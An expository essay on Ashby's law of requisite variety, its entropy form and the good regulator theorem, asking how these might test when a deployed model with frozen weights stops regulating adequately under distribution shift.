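# Requisite variety as a test of when a frozen AI model stops being an adequate regulator

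## Regulators, disturbances and models with fixed weights

Requisite variety is an idea from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines, living things and organisations. The British psychiatrist Ashby (1956) stated it as a law in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*. Roughly, a regulator can hold outcomes steady only as far as its responses vary with the disturbances it meets.

The law of requisite variety is much older than present-day machine learning, but it seems to bear on a common problem there. A company trains a model, fixes its weights and deploys it, but the world keeps changing, and at some point the model is no longer good enough. The law may offer a way to tell when that happens, because it compares what a regulator can do with what its surroundings can do to it. It is harder to say whether the law really provides such a test, and we would first have to define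 most of the terms in that question.

### The water bath

One of Ashby's simplest examples is a thermostat meant to keep a water bath between 36 and 37°C. Without the thermostat, a cold draught, a splash of cold water or a cold flask lowered into the bath would push the temperature out of that range.

Each of these is a *disturbance* (D), a situation from the environment that would push outcomes out of bounds if the regulator did nothing. A *regulator* is anything that acts to keep chosen quantities within acceptable bounds despite disturbances, in this case the thermostat with its heater. Its *response* (R) is the action it takes when it meets a disturbance, such as switching the heater on. The disturbance and response together produce an *outcome* (E), here the temperature the water reaches. The *acceptable set* contains the outcomes that count as good enough. For this bath it is 36 to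 37°C, a range that someone chose and that the physics of the bath doesn't determine. With a narrower range, the same heater might be a poor regulator.

Ashby then supposes that a buyer has to choose between two baths, tests both for a day against similar disturbances, and compares the temperature records. Bath A's record rises and falls, so the buyer can work out from it when heat or cold arrived. Bath B is better because the buyer cannot work this out from its record. Similarly, if a person in an air-conditioned room with the blinds drawn can tell that the day is getting hotter, the air conditioner is failing. Ashby writes that a good regulator "blocks the flow of variety from disturbances to essential variables", which are the quantities that have to stay within bounds.

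Blocking can be passive or active. A tortoise's shell works passively, reducing bites and blows to almost nothing before they reach the tissue inside. A fencer without armour has to watch the opponent and parry each thrust. Plenty of information about the attack reaches the fencer's eyes and sword arm, but if the parrying succeeds, the fencer loses no blood, much as if there had been no duel.

An ordinary thermostat gets less warning than the fencer. It cannot detect a person approaching with a cold flask, so the heater comes on only after the water has started to cool. Ashby shows that this type of regulator cannot be perfect, because it gets its information about disturbances through the temperature it is supposed to hold constant. The better it works, the less information it gets. In practice, small errors provide enough information to prevent large ones, which is usually sufficient for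 a water bath.

### Variety, entropy and mutual information

*Variety* is the number of distinguishable states in a set. Ashby illustrates it with a semaphore that has two arms, each with eight possible positions, which makes 8 × 8 = 64 combinations. An observer too far away to tell one arm from the other can distinguish only 36 of them, so the variety for that observer is 36. A figure for variety therefore means little unless one specifies who or what is doing the distinguishing. This matters a good deal for a model, because its response cannot depend on differences between situations that produce the same input.

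Variety is often easier to work with in *bits*, which are the base-2 logarithm of the count. Each semaphore arm has 3 bits, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, and the two arms together have 3 + 3 = 6. The distant observer's 36 positions come to about 5.2 bits.

A plain count treats a state that turns up once a year like one that turns up every minute. When the states have probabilities, *entropy* is the better measure. Ashby took it from the mathematician Claude Shannon. In plain words it is the average uncertainty about which state will come next, and the formula is

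H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where p is the probability of each state. Imagine a bath that meets only two disturbances, a cold draught and a patch of sunlight. If they are equally likely, the entropy is 1 bit, the same as for a fair coin. If nine disturbances in ten are draughts, it falls to about 0.47 bits, since anyone who always guesses "draught" will usually be right. The count is two in both cases. Ashby attaches a warning to the measure: the probabilities must add up to 1, so nobody can calculate entropy over an incomplete list of possibilities. That condition is easy to meet for a coin and much less easy for an environment that keeps producing new things.

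*Mutual information*, written I(D;R), is the number of bits of information that the response carries about the disturbance. It equals the entropy of the disturbance minus the uncertainty that remains once the response is known. In the bath example, where draughts and sunlight are equally likely, I(D;R) is 1 bit if the heater comes on for every draught and goes off for every patch of sunlight, because the disturbance can then be identified from the heater alone. If the heater is always on, I(D;R) is zero. If the heater does the wrong thing one time in ten for each disturbance, I(D;R) is about 0.53 bits, only about half of the information carried by a heater that is always right.

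A heater wired backwards, so that it turns on for sunlight and off for draughts, also scores the full 1 bit. Mutual information measures how strongly responses depend on disturbances, so it can be high even when every response is wrong.

### What stays fixed in a frozen model

A machine-learning model uses a large set of numbers, called *weights*, to turn inputs into outputs, and training adjusts these weights. A *frozen model* is a deployed model whose weights do not change between releases, though its context, memory and tools may change.

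According to *Model IDs and versioning*, by the AI company Anthropic, each identifier for a Claude model refers to a single snapshot, and an updated version gets a new identifier. Anthropic can still change the systems around the weights, such as the safety classifiers and the logic that samples the output, so users will occasionally notice small differences in behaviour.

According to *Memento-Skills* (2026), most language-model agents (models that carry out tasks by taking actions) are frozen because updating weights continually is expensive and complex. A fixed version also appeals to customers, who can test it once and know that the next request will go to the same weights. There are research exceptions, such as the model described in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), which edits its own weights and also repairs a damaged copy of itself.

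Everything that reaches a frozen model from outside can change. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review, contrasts the static weights with the memory, skills and tools that developers now keep separate from them. A language model's output depends on its *context*, the text it receives along with a request. *Decoupling Memory from Context* (2026) lists instructions, demonstrations, strategies and evidence among the things that developers put there, and notes that people can inspect and edit a memory kept in this form, or move it to another agent. Without such a memory, an agent keeps nothing of what it worked out. *Learning on the Job* (2026) describes agents that solve a hard problem one day and have to start over when it comes back. How much a frozen model can gain through its context should be measured case by case.

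This leaves some ambiguity about what "the model" includes. Ashby described the same ambiguity in a calculator that stores a mark on magnetic tape. An observer who can examine the tape will explain the next output by the machine's present state. An observer who cannot examine it has to refer to a switch that an operator closed ten minutes ago, and will insist that the machine has memory. They do not really disagree, because one is describing the calculator with its tape and the other is describing it without the tape. Likewise, a set of weights and the same weights with a growing store of notes are different regulators. One could be adequate where the other is not, so anyone judging adequacy has to say what the model includes.

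### In what sense a model is a regulator

Models other than language models can also be frozen. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a cat detector that a company trains on pictures of cats and dogs. The company builds the detector into a cat door that should let in only cats, installs the door in a customer's house and never updates the detector again.

The cat door fits Ashby's scheme fairly well. The disturbances are the animals that arrive, and a door that was always locked or always unlocked would be wrong for some of them. The door can respond by unlocking or staying locked. The outcome is acceptable if the customer's cats are indoors and every other animal is outside.

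The regulator is the whole cat door, and the detector is only one part of it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) divides control into sensing, decision-making and intervention, which run in a loop. In the cat door, the camera senses, the model decides and the lock intervenes. Regulation can fail at sensing or intervention even when the model's weights are not the cause. Ashby gives the examples of a driver who lacks information because rain obscures the windscreen, and a ship whose rudder has stuck, where information would not help.

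Suppose the lock is removed and the detector only writes "cat" or "dog" in a log that nobody reads. Its weights and accuracy are unchanged, and its output carries as much information about the animals as before, but it regulates nothing because the outcome no longer depends on what it does. A classifier, meaning a model that assigns inputs to categories, is therefore part of a regulator only if something or someone acts on the category. Similarly, a monitor, meaning a model that watches a process and raises an alarm, is a regulator only together with whoever answers the alarm. If that person has stopped looking, nothing is regulated, even if the monitor is perfect. An agent comes closest to being a regulator by itself, since it can gather information with its tools, choose an action and carry it out.

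The comparison is also inexact because a thermostat has a sharp acceptable set, whereas a language model's summary may be better or worse by degrees. Ashby allows for this. An animal can pass through many degrees of dehydration before it dies of thirst, and a return from halfway can still be called regulation. Someone still has to decide where the acceptable range ends. Calling the model a regulator does not imply that it has aims. Chin and colleagues separate the entity that sets a goal from the system it uses to reach it, and a truck's brakes can serve a goal that neither the brakes nor the driver chose.

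A harder problem arises when responses alter the disturbances. In the bath, switching on the heater does not cause more draughts. The textbook chapter describes a hypothetical lender whose model associates Oxford shoes with repayment and sneakers with default. If the lender acts on this, applicants soon notice and all start wearing Oxfords, without becoming any more creditworthy. Deploying the model has changed the environment, and its weights now encode a pattern that no longer holds.

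### How the environment can move

*Distribution shift* is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. It is not the same as a disturbance. For example, a fox at the cat door is a disturbance, while a winter in which most visitors are foxes is a distribution shift.

*Environment and Distribution Shift* describes the standard kinds of distribution shift. They differ in which part of the relation between the input x and the right answer y changes and which part stays the same.

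| What changes | What stays the same | Usual name | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The inputs, P(x) | The right answer for a given input, P(y given x) | Covariate shift | A detector trained on photographs of cats and dogs meets cartoons of them |
| How common each answer is, P(y) | What the inputs look like for each answer, P(x given y) | Label shift | A disease becomes more common, while its symptoms stay as they were |
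| The right answer for a given input, P(y given x) | Possibly everything about the inputs | Concept shift, or *concept drift* | The same soft drink has a different name in another part of the United States |

These are an analyst's assumptions about a change, and real changes may not satisfy them. They also overlap more than the table shows. When a disease becomes more common, a patient with the same symptoms is usually more likely to have it, so label shift also tends to change the best diagnosis for a given patient.

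Each kind of shift poses a different problem for a regulator. Under covariate shift, disturbances arrive in unfamiliar forms or in new proportions. Under label shift, the situations that call for each response become more or less frequent. Concept drift is the hardest for a frozen model, because a response that used to bring an acceptable outcome stops doing so although the input looks the same. In the chapter's extreme example, every "cat" becomes a "dog" overnight but the pictures stay the same, so nobody could discover the change by studying them. The chapter concludes that learning a classifier that will withstand the change is impossible without some assumption about how the old and new data relate.

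Some models keep working by luck after their environment shifts, just as a cat door that keeps out dogs may also keep out foxes. Evidence of a shift is therefore not enough to show that a model has become inadequate.

Requisite variety might provide a test of when a frozen model stops being an adequate regulator. A frozen model is a regulator, or part of one, whose weights stay fixed while the disturbances change. Ashby's law limits what any regulator can achieve, given how much its responses vary with the disturbances it meets. To turn that limit into a test, whoever is responsible for a deployed model would have to state which disturbances matter and which outcomes are acceptable, measure how much the model's responses vary with those disturbances, and find the point at which that variation is no longer enough, preferably before the outcomes go wrong.

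## What the law of requisite variety proves

Ashby derives the law from a game, setting regulation aside until the proof is done. Two players, D and R, can both see a table of letters. D picks a row, then R, who knows which row it is, picks a column. The letter where the row and column cross is the outcome, and R wins if it is *a*.

| D's move | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
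| 3 | c | b | a |

With this table, R can win every time by answering 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. R could also force *b* every time, or *c*.

In regulation, D's move is the disturbance and R's move is the response. The *outcome table* lists the outcome for each pair of disturbance and response. It represents whatever the regulator has to take for granted, such as the physics of a water bath. Most tables are less convenient than this one, so Ashby looks for a general statement about how well R can do.

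### Nine disturbances and three responses

Little can be said about an arbitrary table, so Ashby requires that no column contain the same outcome twice. Whenever D changes rows, R must then change columns or accept a different outcome. The three response columns in Ashby's table below meet this condition. The last column, which is not Ashby's, shows one way R can keep the number of different outcomes low.

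| D's move | α | β | γ | R's reply for few outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | f | f | k | γ, giving k |
| 2 | k | e | f | α, giving k |
| 3 | m | k | a | β, giving k |
| 4 | b | b | b | β, giving b |
| 5 | c | q | c | α, giving c |
| 6 | h | h | m | β, giving h |
| 7 | j | d | d | α, giving j |
| 8 | a | p | j | γ, giving j |
| 9 | l | n | h | γ, giving h |

Suppose R is aiming for *k*. Column α has a *k* only in row 2, column β only in row 3, and column γ only in row 1. R can therefore reach *k* for at most three of the nine disturbances, however well it plays. The same limit applies to any other target, because no column contains the same letter twice.

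This also limits how uniform the outcomes can be. If D plays all nine rows, R gets nine results, and no letter can account for more than three of them, so at least 9/3 = 3 different letters must occur. With r rows and c columns, the minimum is r/c, rounded up to a whole number. This is the law of requisite variety in its simplest form. Ashby derives it by going through the table row by row. R can keep to one letter only by using a new column for each row, and all three columns have been used after three rows.

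In this table, R cannot reduce the number of outcomes to three. Row 4 gives *b* whatever R does, and row 5 gives *c* or *q*, which appear in no other row. R can get *k* from rows 1 to 3, *h* from rows 6 and 9, and *j* from rows 7 and 8. No strategy produces fewer than these five outcomes. The proof uses only the number of rows, the number of columns and the condition on repeats, so an unlucky arrangement of letters doesn't change the bound, although it can greatly increase the number of outcomes R is left with.

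The argument also applies when the acceptable set has several members. If it contains m letters, c responses can handle at most m × c disturbances. Accepting both *k* and *h* would raise the limit from three to six, though R can handle only five here.

### The law in bits, and buffering

Measured in bits, the varieties subtract instead of dividing:

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R).

For the table above, the minimum is 3.170 − 1.585 = 1.585 bits, which is the base-2 logarithm of 3, the number of outcomes. Doubling the number of responses in R adds one bit to its variety and lowers the minimum by one bit. Ashby's slogan for this is "variety can destroy variety".

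The condition on repeated outcomes is a strong one, and Ashby goes on to relax it. Here is a table of Ashby's that breaks it, with an extra column at the end for the replies that produce *a*:

| D's move | α | β | γ | δ | Replies that give a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | d | a | a | γ or δ |
| 2 | a | d | a | d | α or γ |
| 3 | d | a | a | a | β, γ or δ |
| 4 | d | b | a | b | only γ |
| 5 | d | a | b | d | only β |

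If the target is *a*, R can play γ every time without looking and win against four of D's five moves, because the situation itself absorbs most of the variety in D. *Buffering*, written K, is the variety absorbed without any action by the regulator, where giving the same response every time counts as no action. Insulation around a water bath is a physical example.

Suppose that no outcome appears more than k times in any column. Each response can then produce a given outcome from at most k disturbances, so c responses can produce it from at most k × c, and at least r/(k × c) outcomes must occur. In bits,

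V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K, where K = log₂ k.

In this table k is 4, because column γ has four *a*'s. Since 5/4 is more than 1, R needs at least two responses to hold the outcome constant. Two are enough here, because R can play γ against rows 1 to 4 and β against row 5. Five disturbances therefore don't always require five responses.

The size of K depends on how finely one describes the outcomes. A cat door may have only two responses to a hundred kinds of animal. If the outcome is simply "the right animals are indoors", then staying locked gives the same outcome for dogs, foxes and everything else that should stay out, so K is large. If "dog outside" and "fox outside" count as separate outcomes, K is much smaller, but the acceptable set is correspondingly larger. Either description is legitimate, but combining the large K with the large acceptable set counts the same tolerance twice and makes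 the regulator's task look easier than it is.

### The entropy form

The counting argument treats all disturbances alike and doesn't allow for a regulator that sometimes acts at random. Entropy handles both. Write H(E|R) for the uncertainty about the outcome that remains, on average, once the response is known, and H(D|R) for the same thing with the disturbance. The assumption is now

H(E|R) ≥ H(D|R) − K.

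When the response is held fixed, the outcomes are at most K bits less uncertain than the disturbances. The earlier limit on repeats is a special case, because someone who knows both the response and the outcome can narrow the disturbance to at most k possibilities, which leaves at most log₂ k bits of uncertainty.

The proof takes two lines:

H(E) ≥ H(E|R) ≥ H(D|R) − K

H(D|R) = H(D) − I(D;R), and therefore **H(E) ≥ H(D) − I(D;R) − K**.

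The first step holds because learning the response cannot, on average, make anyone less certain about the outcome. The second is the assumption. The second line is just the definition of mutual information. (Readers who compare this with Ashby's chapter will find two slips there. Section 11/8 has H_D(E) in its final formula where the derivation requires H_D(R), and section 11/9 takes the logarithm of V_R, which is already a logarithm.)

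I(D;R) has replaced V(R) in the formula, so the bound now depends on how much the response depends on the disturbance. Having many responses only makes a high dependence possible. Suppose D plays all nine rows of the earlier table equally often. If R always plays α, the outcome has 3.17 bits of entropy, the same as D. If R picks one of the three columns at random without looking at the row, it uses more variety, but I(D;R) is zero and the entropy of the outcome rises to 3.68 bits, with fourteen different letters occurring instead of nine. If R looks at the row and plays the five-outcome strategy, using each column three times, I(D;R) is 1.585 bits and the entropy of the outcome falls to 2.20 bits, compared with a lower bound of 1.585 bits.

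*The Law of Requisite Knowledge*, a page about a related principle, gives an equivalent formula that it credits to the systems theorist Aulin:

H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R) − K.

H(R|D) is the uncertainty that remains about the regulator's response once the disturbance is known, which the page describes as the regulator's ignorance. If the disturbance completely determines the response, H(R|D) is zero and all of the regulator's variety counts. If the response is unrelated to the disturbance, H(R|D) equals H(R) and the two terms cancel. Under the "Control Theorem" in *Computational Mechanics*, a weaker version of Ashby's law, a controller can reduce the uncertainty in what it controls by at most its own entropy. This is true because I(D;R) cannot exceed H(R), but the limit is often far higher than the reduction the controller can achieve.

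We can also turn the inequality around to ask what a regulator needs. If every outcome has to fall in an acceptable set with m members, H(E) can be at most log₂ m. So the regulator needs

I(D;R) ≥ H(D) − K − log₂ m.

A regulator with less than the requisite variety is certain to let some outcomes fall outside the acceptable set, but one with more may still fail to keep them all inside it.

Freezing a model's weights fixes how it turns inputs into outputs, but not I(D;R), which also depends on how often each disturbance occurs. For the heater that is always right, I(D;R) falls from 1 bit to about 0.47 when draughts become nine in ten disturbances, because H(D) falls by the same amount. The heater works as well as before, but there is less to regulate. A drop in I(D;R) is a bad sign only if the amount needed has not dropped as well.

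Girolami, Schmidt and Adesso (2015), in *Towards Quantum Cybernetics*, also interpret the law in terms of mutual information. They caution that the usual interpretation of entropy in communication theory assumes a very long series of independent repetitions. For a process that runs only once, or whose successive runs influence each other, they would return to Ashby's counting form or use other kinds of entropy. The inequality still holds for any probabilities, but it is hard to say what an average number of bits means for an event that happens once.

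### Correction channels and feedback

In *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems* (1958, reprinted in 1991), Ashby recalls that he found the law while working on biology. Only later did he notice that it was related to a theorem about telecommunications, Theorem 10 in Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948).

Shannon imagines a line that carries 1,000 binary digits per second, with zeros and ones equally likely. Noise flips one digit in a hundred. An observer who can see both the original message and the received one sends corrections to the receiver over a second line, the *correction channel*. There are about ten errors per second, but correcting them takes about 81 bits per second because the receiver must be told where they are. Shannon calls this quantity the *equivocation*, the uncertainty about the original message that remains after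 one has seen the received message. Shannon proves in Theorem 10 that a correction channel with this capacity can remove all but an arbitrarily small fraction of the errors, and that a channel with less capacity cannot.

The second half of the theorem corresponds to Ashby's law. Shannon's noise is the disturbance, the correction channel is the regulator, and the message to be restored is a constant, because a regulator is meant to produce the same acceptable outcome every time. Shannon's proof is that a correction signal can remove at most as much uncertainty as its own entropy, so if the equivocation is larger, some uncertainty must remain.

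The first half has no counterpart in Ashby's law. A receiver who knows that a digit is wrong can always flip it back, but a regulator may know which disturbance has arrived and still have no response that leads to the right outcome. In the nine-row table, R knows D's move, yet row 4 still gives *b*.

A later theorem brings the result closer to feedback control, where the controller senses the state of the system it is acting on. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), compare this with *open-loop* control, where the controller acts without sensing anything. Let X be the state of the system, C the state of the controller, and ΔH the amount by which control reduces the system's entropy. Then

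ΔH(closed loop) ≤ ΔH(open loop, at most) + I(X;C).

Each bit that the controller senses therefore lets it reduce entropy by at most one bit more than it could have without sensing anything. Their simplest example is a system with two states, 0 and 1, and a controller that can either leave the state alone or flip it. Suppose the two states are equally likely. A controller that doesn't know the state can't make it more predictable, because the two states remain equally likely whether or not it flips them. A controller that knows the state can use that one bit of information to remove one bit of entropy, by flipping every 1 and leaving every 0 so that the system always ends in 0.

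The open-loop term plays the same role as Ashby's K. In *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, Touchette and Lloyd trace it to actions that send many starting states to fewer final states. Such an action reduces uncertainty without any sensing, much as a hand brake brings a car to rest from many different speeds.

The open-loop term has to be the most entropy that any fixed action could remove from any starting distribution. Suppose there are four equally likely states and two actions. The first action sends states 1 and 2 to state 1 and leaves 3 and 4 where they are. The second sends states 3 and 4 to state 1, and moves 1 to 3 and 2 to 4. Either action, used blindly, reduces the entropy from 2 bits to 1.5. A controller that senses one bit, whether the state is in the lower or upper pair, can send everything to state 1, which removes all 2 bits. This is more than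 the 0.5 bits removed by blind action plus the 1 bit sensed. The theorem still holds because the open-loop maximum here is 1 bit, which a fixed action achieves from a different starting distribution. Similarly, measuring buffering by running a system with a constant response and seeing how much variety disappears can underestimate K, which makes the regulator seem to need more information than it does.

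The open-loop term can also be negative. In some chaotic systems, every action available to the controller spreads nearby states further apart. Touchette and Lloyd show that if even the best action adds some number of bits of uncertainty at each step, the controller has to sense at least that many bits per step to keep the uncertainty from growing.

### Is the law a tautology?

Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, denies that requisite variety is a generally applicable law and calls it "a limited tautology". Dewhurst argues that people who treat it as an empirical truth ignore a wide class of phenomena that contradict it and may overlook good options when designing a controller. Dewhurst still accepts that it describes one useful strategy among others.

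Ashby had already conceded much of this. He writes that the law "owes nothing to experiment", and compares it to the fact that four objects can form a square while three cannot. No new electronic circuit could overturn it, because it is a statement about how letters can fit into a rectangular table. Experiments are needed only to find out what the table is for a real system.

The law is a tautology if that means anything that follows from its own assumptions, but then so is the rest of mathematics. A more interesting objection is that the law is too obvious to be useful. Ashby partly agrees, since a press photographer with twenty subjects at different distances and exposures obviously needs a camera with at least twenty settings. He thinks the law becomes useful in large systems, where intuition is less reliable. *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, a notebook on Ashby, similarly describes the law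 as a very simple theorem with profound consequences.

One of Ashby's exercises gives some support to this. A general faces ten enemy divisions, each of which can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day, for a total of ten million. Ten signallers bring in the intelligence. Each can send 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day, at 2 bits per letter, so the general receives at most 576,000 bits a day. Even if the intelligence were perfect, the general can dictate orders at only 500 bits a minute for twelve hours, or 360,000 bits a day. Complete regulation is therefore impossible unless much of the enemy's variety doesn't matter, and a cleverer general would not help. I think most people would find this hard to see without the arithmetic. Hiring more signallers would also be pointless unless the general could issue more orders.

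Whether a phenomenon contradicts the law depends on which version of the law is meant. Principia Cybernetica Web's dictionary entry *Law of Requisite Variety* includes the often-quoted version, in which the regulator must have at least as much variety as the system it regulates. Heylighen and Joslyn reject this strong form in *The Law of Requisite Variety*, on the same site, and give a bacterium as a counterexample. It has to find food and avoid poisons in a complicated environment, but its only two actions are to increase or decrease the rate of its random movements. This is normally enough for it to end up somewhere favourable.

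The bacterium refutes the strong form, as does Ashby's own table in which two responses deal with five disturbances. It does not refute the inequality that includes K. Heylighen and Joslyn attribute the bacterium's success to buffering, the spontaneous decrease of variety. Repetition probably helps too. A bacterium that chooses between two actions ten times has 1,024 possible sequences, and Ashby allows a response to be a whole pattern of actions, like the signals a railway signalman sets for several trains at once.

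But if this defence lets K be whatever is left over after one has seen how well the bacterium does, no observation could ever count against the law, and Dewhurst's complaint would be justified in practice. To avoid this, one has to estimate K separately, from the outcomes that fixed responses produce, before using the inequality to judge a regulator. This would be difficult for a bacterium but seems feasible, at least roughly, for many engineered systems.

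Dewhurst's warning about design also seems right to me if aimed at the strong form. A designer who believes that only more responses can help will not think of insulating the bath. Heylighen and Joslyn advise maximising a system's internal variety because the disturbances it might meet are unlimited. The law doesn't support this as a general rule. When R chose columns at random in the nine-row table, extra variety made the outcomes less predictable.

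### What the bound leaves out

The inequality constrains how spread out the outcomes are, regardless of which outcomes are good. In the first of Ashby's tables, R can answer 1 with γ, 2 with β and 3 with α, which makes the outcome *c* every time. The outcome's entropy is then zero, the minimum, but R loses every game. Touchette and Lloyd describe the ability to limit entropy as necessary for control but not sufficient. Girolami and colleagues make the same point about final states that are equally certain but not equally desirable, and suggest judging regulation by a cost function, which assigns a number to how bad each result is.

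Having enough variety also doesn't guarantee having the right responses. In another of Ashby's exercises, a butler is waiting for a guest who may be Mr. A, Mrs. B or Mr. C. Mr. A drinks sherry or wine, Mrs. B drinks gin or brandy, and Mr. C drinks red wine, brandy or sherry. The cellar contains whisky, gin and sherry, so the butler can serve any of them, with gin for Mrs. B and sherry for either of the others. If the cellar held whisky, rum and beer, the butler would have just as many drinks to offer, but none that any of the guests wanted. Counting the drinks would not distinguish the two cellars, so one has to consult the outcome table.

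The proof also takes the set of disturbances, D, as given, and choosing that set is a separate problem. Ashby shows that D can include a great deal. A cyclist who meets traffic and gusts of wind at the same time faces one compound disturbance with two parts. If an unsteady electricity supply makes the outcome table unreliable, the fluctuations belong in D as well, and the regulator may then need a more complicated set of responses. Leaving them out underestimates H(D) and therefore the information the regulator needs. The proof also does not cover how the regulator should work internally or whether it must contain a model of its environment, which is the subject of the good regulator theorem.

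These gaps matter most when the environment changes. Suppose rows 1 and 2 of the first table exchange their contents while R keeps playing the strategy that used to win. R now gets *c* from row 1 and *b* from row 2, and wins only when D plays 3. But D makes the same moves with the same frequencies and R gives the same responses, so I(D;R) is unchanged, and K is still zero. The bound therefore still permits perfect regulation, and a player who learned of the exchange could achieve it at once by swapping its responses to D's moves 1 and 2.

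## Whether a good regulator must contain a model of its environment

The player who starts losing after two rows of Ashby's table are swapped still has enough responses, but no longer knows which outcome each one produces. So perhaps a regulator needs a model of what it regulates, as well as enough variety.

*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) proves a much weaker theorem than its title states. Several later results come closer to the title's claim. They differ in how much they allow the environment to change, which is what matters for a frozen model.

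### The 1970 theorem

Conant and Ashby distinguish the disturbance from the state S of the system it acts on. When a hunter shoots at a pheasant, the disturbances include the wind and the angle at which the bird appears. The system's state covers the motion of the bird and the gun, and the regulator is in the hunter's brain. A fixed table gives the outcome for each combination of the system's state and the regulator's response.

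A regulator is then a set of probabilities p(R|S), which give the chance of each response in each state. The states themselves occur with fixed probabilities p(S). Conant and Ashby begin with a set of good outcomes, such as those in which the shot hits the bird, but they then switch to another standard. They count a regulator as *optimal* if it makes the entropy of the outcome, H(E), as low as possible. Their theorem is that the responses of the simplest optimal regulator are related to the system's states by a mapping

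h: S → R.

The simplest optimal regulator is a mapping from states to responses, so it always gives the same response to the same state and never acts at random.

The proof uses the fact that entropy falls when probability moves from a rarer outcome to a more common one. For example, three states might have probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The first always leads to outcome *a* and the third always leads to *b*, but in the second the regulator can bring about either. If it chooses by tossing a coin, *a* occurs 60% of the time and the entropy is 0.97 bits. If it always chooses *a*, *a* occurs 70% of the time and the entropy falls to 0.88 bits.

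The same argument works in general. If a regulator uses two responses in the same state and they lead to different outcomes, shifting probability towards the more common outcome would lower the entropy, so the regulator is not optimal. All the responses that an optimal regulator uses in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome. Keeping only one of these responses for each state does not change the outcomes, and it makes the regulator a mapping from states to responses.

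This last step depends on the word "simplest". In row 4 of Ashby's nine-row table, every response gives *b*, so a regulator can choose at random there and do just as well. Conant and Ashby concede that such regulators can be just as successful without being models, but call them "unnecessarily complex".

### What the theorem leaves unproved

So the "every" in the title is wrong by their own account. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, credit the mathematician John Baez (2016) and John Wentworth (2021) with noticing this earlier. Baez also made the more basic complaint that the original paper doesn't clearly state its hypotheses and conclusion.

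People usually expect a model of a system to help them predict it, but in the good regulator theorem any deterministic rule from states to responses counts as a model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, point out that the rule could be a constant function, which assigns the same action to every state. In Ashby's table with buffering, if the one disturbance that γ cannot handle never occurs, always playing γ is optimal and could hardly be simpler, so it counts as a model of four states that it does not distinguish. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, gives an example at the other extreme, a regulator that just copies the system's state to its output.

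Conant and Ashby discuss many kinds of likeness, from a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral to a subway map, and acknowledge that one could make almost any such claim true by adjusting the definitions. They still conclude that designers must make models and that the brain must model its environment, but neither conclusion follows if the "model" may be a constant.

The theorem also assumes that the regulator knows the system's state perfectly, since p(R|S) lets it respond to S directly. Conant and Ashby mainly have in mind regulators that sense the cause of a disturbance, as a cow does when its skin detects icy air and its body produces more heat before its blood cools. Even these regulators usually have incomplete evidence. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* relaxes a different assumption by allowing chance to affect the outcome even when the state and response are fixed.

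Finally, minimum entropy is a poor standard of success, since a regulator can meet it by losing every game in the same way.

### Versions that do require a model

Wentworth repairs the theorem in stages. The regulator now receives an input X instead of the state itself, and it aims to maximise expected utility, the average value of the outcomes. If two inputs give the same probabilities for the system's state, the regulator faces the same decision problem in both cases. A regulator with no needless complexity therefore responds to both in the same way, so its response depends only on the *posterior*, the probabilities of the possible states given the input.

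This still doesn't show that the regulator works out the posterior internally, since a lookup table could give the same answers. To rule that out, Wentworth has the regulator receive X, keep only a summary M of it in memory, and later receive a second input Y that determines which decision it has to make.

Similarly, a night nurse can leave the day nurse a note saying just "yes" or "no" if the only possible question is whether to call a surgeon, but the note has to record how likely each condition is if the day nurse might have to decide almost anything about the patient. Wentworth requires the possible decisions to be varied enough that, for any two inputs with different posteriors, at least one value of Y makes the best decisions differ, so the two inputs need different summaries. Inputs with the same posterior never need different summaries, so a memory that stores as little as possible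 will merge them. M is therefore the posterior in some encoding.

A frozen model fits this setup if X is its training data, M is its weights and Y is the input it receives after deployment. The result then gives a reason for a system that has to do many things well to store information about the world instead of a list of answers. But the result holds only if the regulator is optimal and stores no unnecessary information, and ordinary training guarantees neither.

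Control theory has a related but more exact result, the *internal model principle*. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) explains that to regulate perfectly against a given class of signals, a controller must contain a dynamical copy of whatever generates them. The classical result applies to linear systems whose rules stay the same over time, and nonlinear versions need extra assumptions. For example, a controller that completely cancels a steady hum needs something inside it that oscillates at the same frequency. It can then also cancel a louder hum, or one that starts at a different moment. If the hum moves from 50 to 60 cycles per second, a controller with a fixed oscillator will no longer cancel it completely.

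Ruffini's own theorem treats regulation as compression. Δ is the number of bits by which turning the regulator on reduces the length of the shortest program that could produce the system's output. The regulator has a model of the world, in Ruffini's sense, if describing the two together takes fewer bits than describing them separately, and the number of bits saved is the information they share. Given the output, the probability of any particular pair of world and regulator is at most a constant times 2^(shared bits − Δ), so this limit halves with each bit by which the shared information falls short of Δ.

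But the limit applies to each pair separately, so many pairs whose members share little information could still be likely together. A one-line program that switches off a noisy machine makes the machine's output very simple, yet the program is too short to share more than a few bits with the machine.

### Regulators as coupled machines

Virgo and colleagues ask instead what an observer can read into a successful regulator. They describe the agent and its environment as two machines that run in discrete steps without any randomness. If x is the agent's state and y the environment's, each step consists of

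a = r(x), then (y′, o) = e(y, a), then x′ = u(x, o).

The agent's state x determines an action a. The action and the environment's state y determine the environment's next state y′ and a sensor value o, which helps determine the agent's next state. Together the agent and environment form a closed system whose state is the pair (x, y).

The observer chooses a *good set* of acceptable pairs. What counts as acceptable can depend on the environment, as with the temperature of a room, or on the agent itself, as with an animal's body temperature. A step from a pair in the good set may lead out of it, so Virgo and colleagues define a *regulating set*, a non-empty part of the good set that the dynamics never leave. If one exists, they call the agent a good regulator, because from any starting point in the regulating set it will stay in the good set forever.

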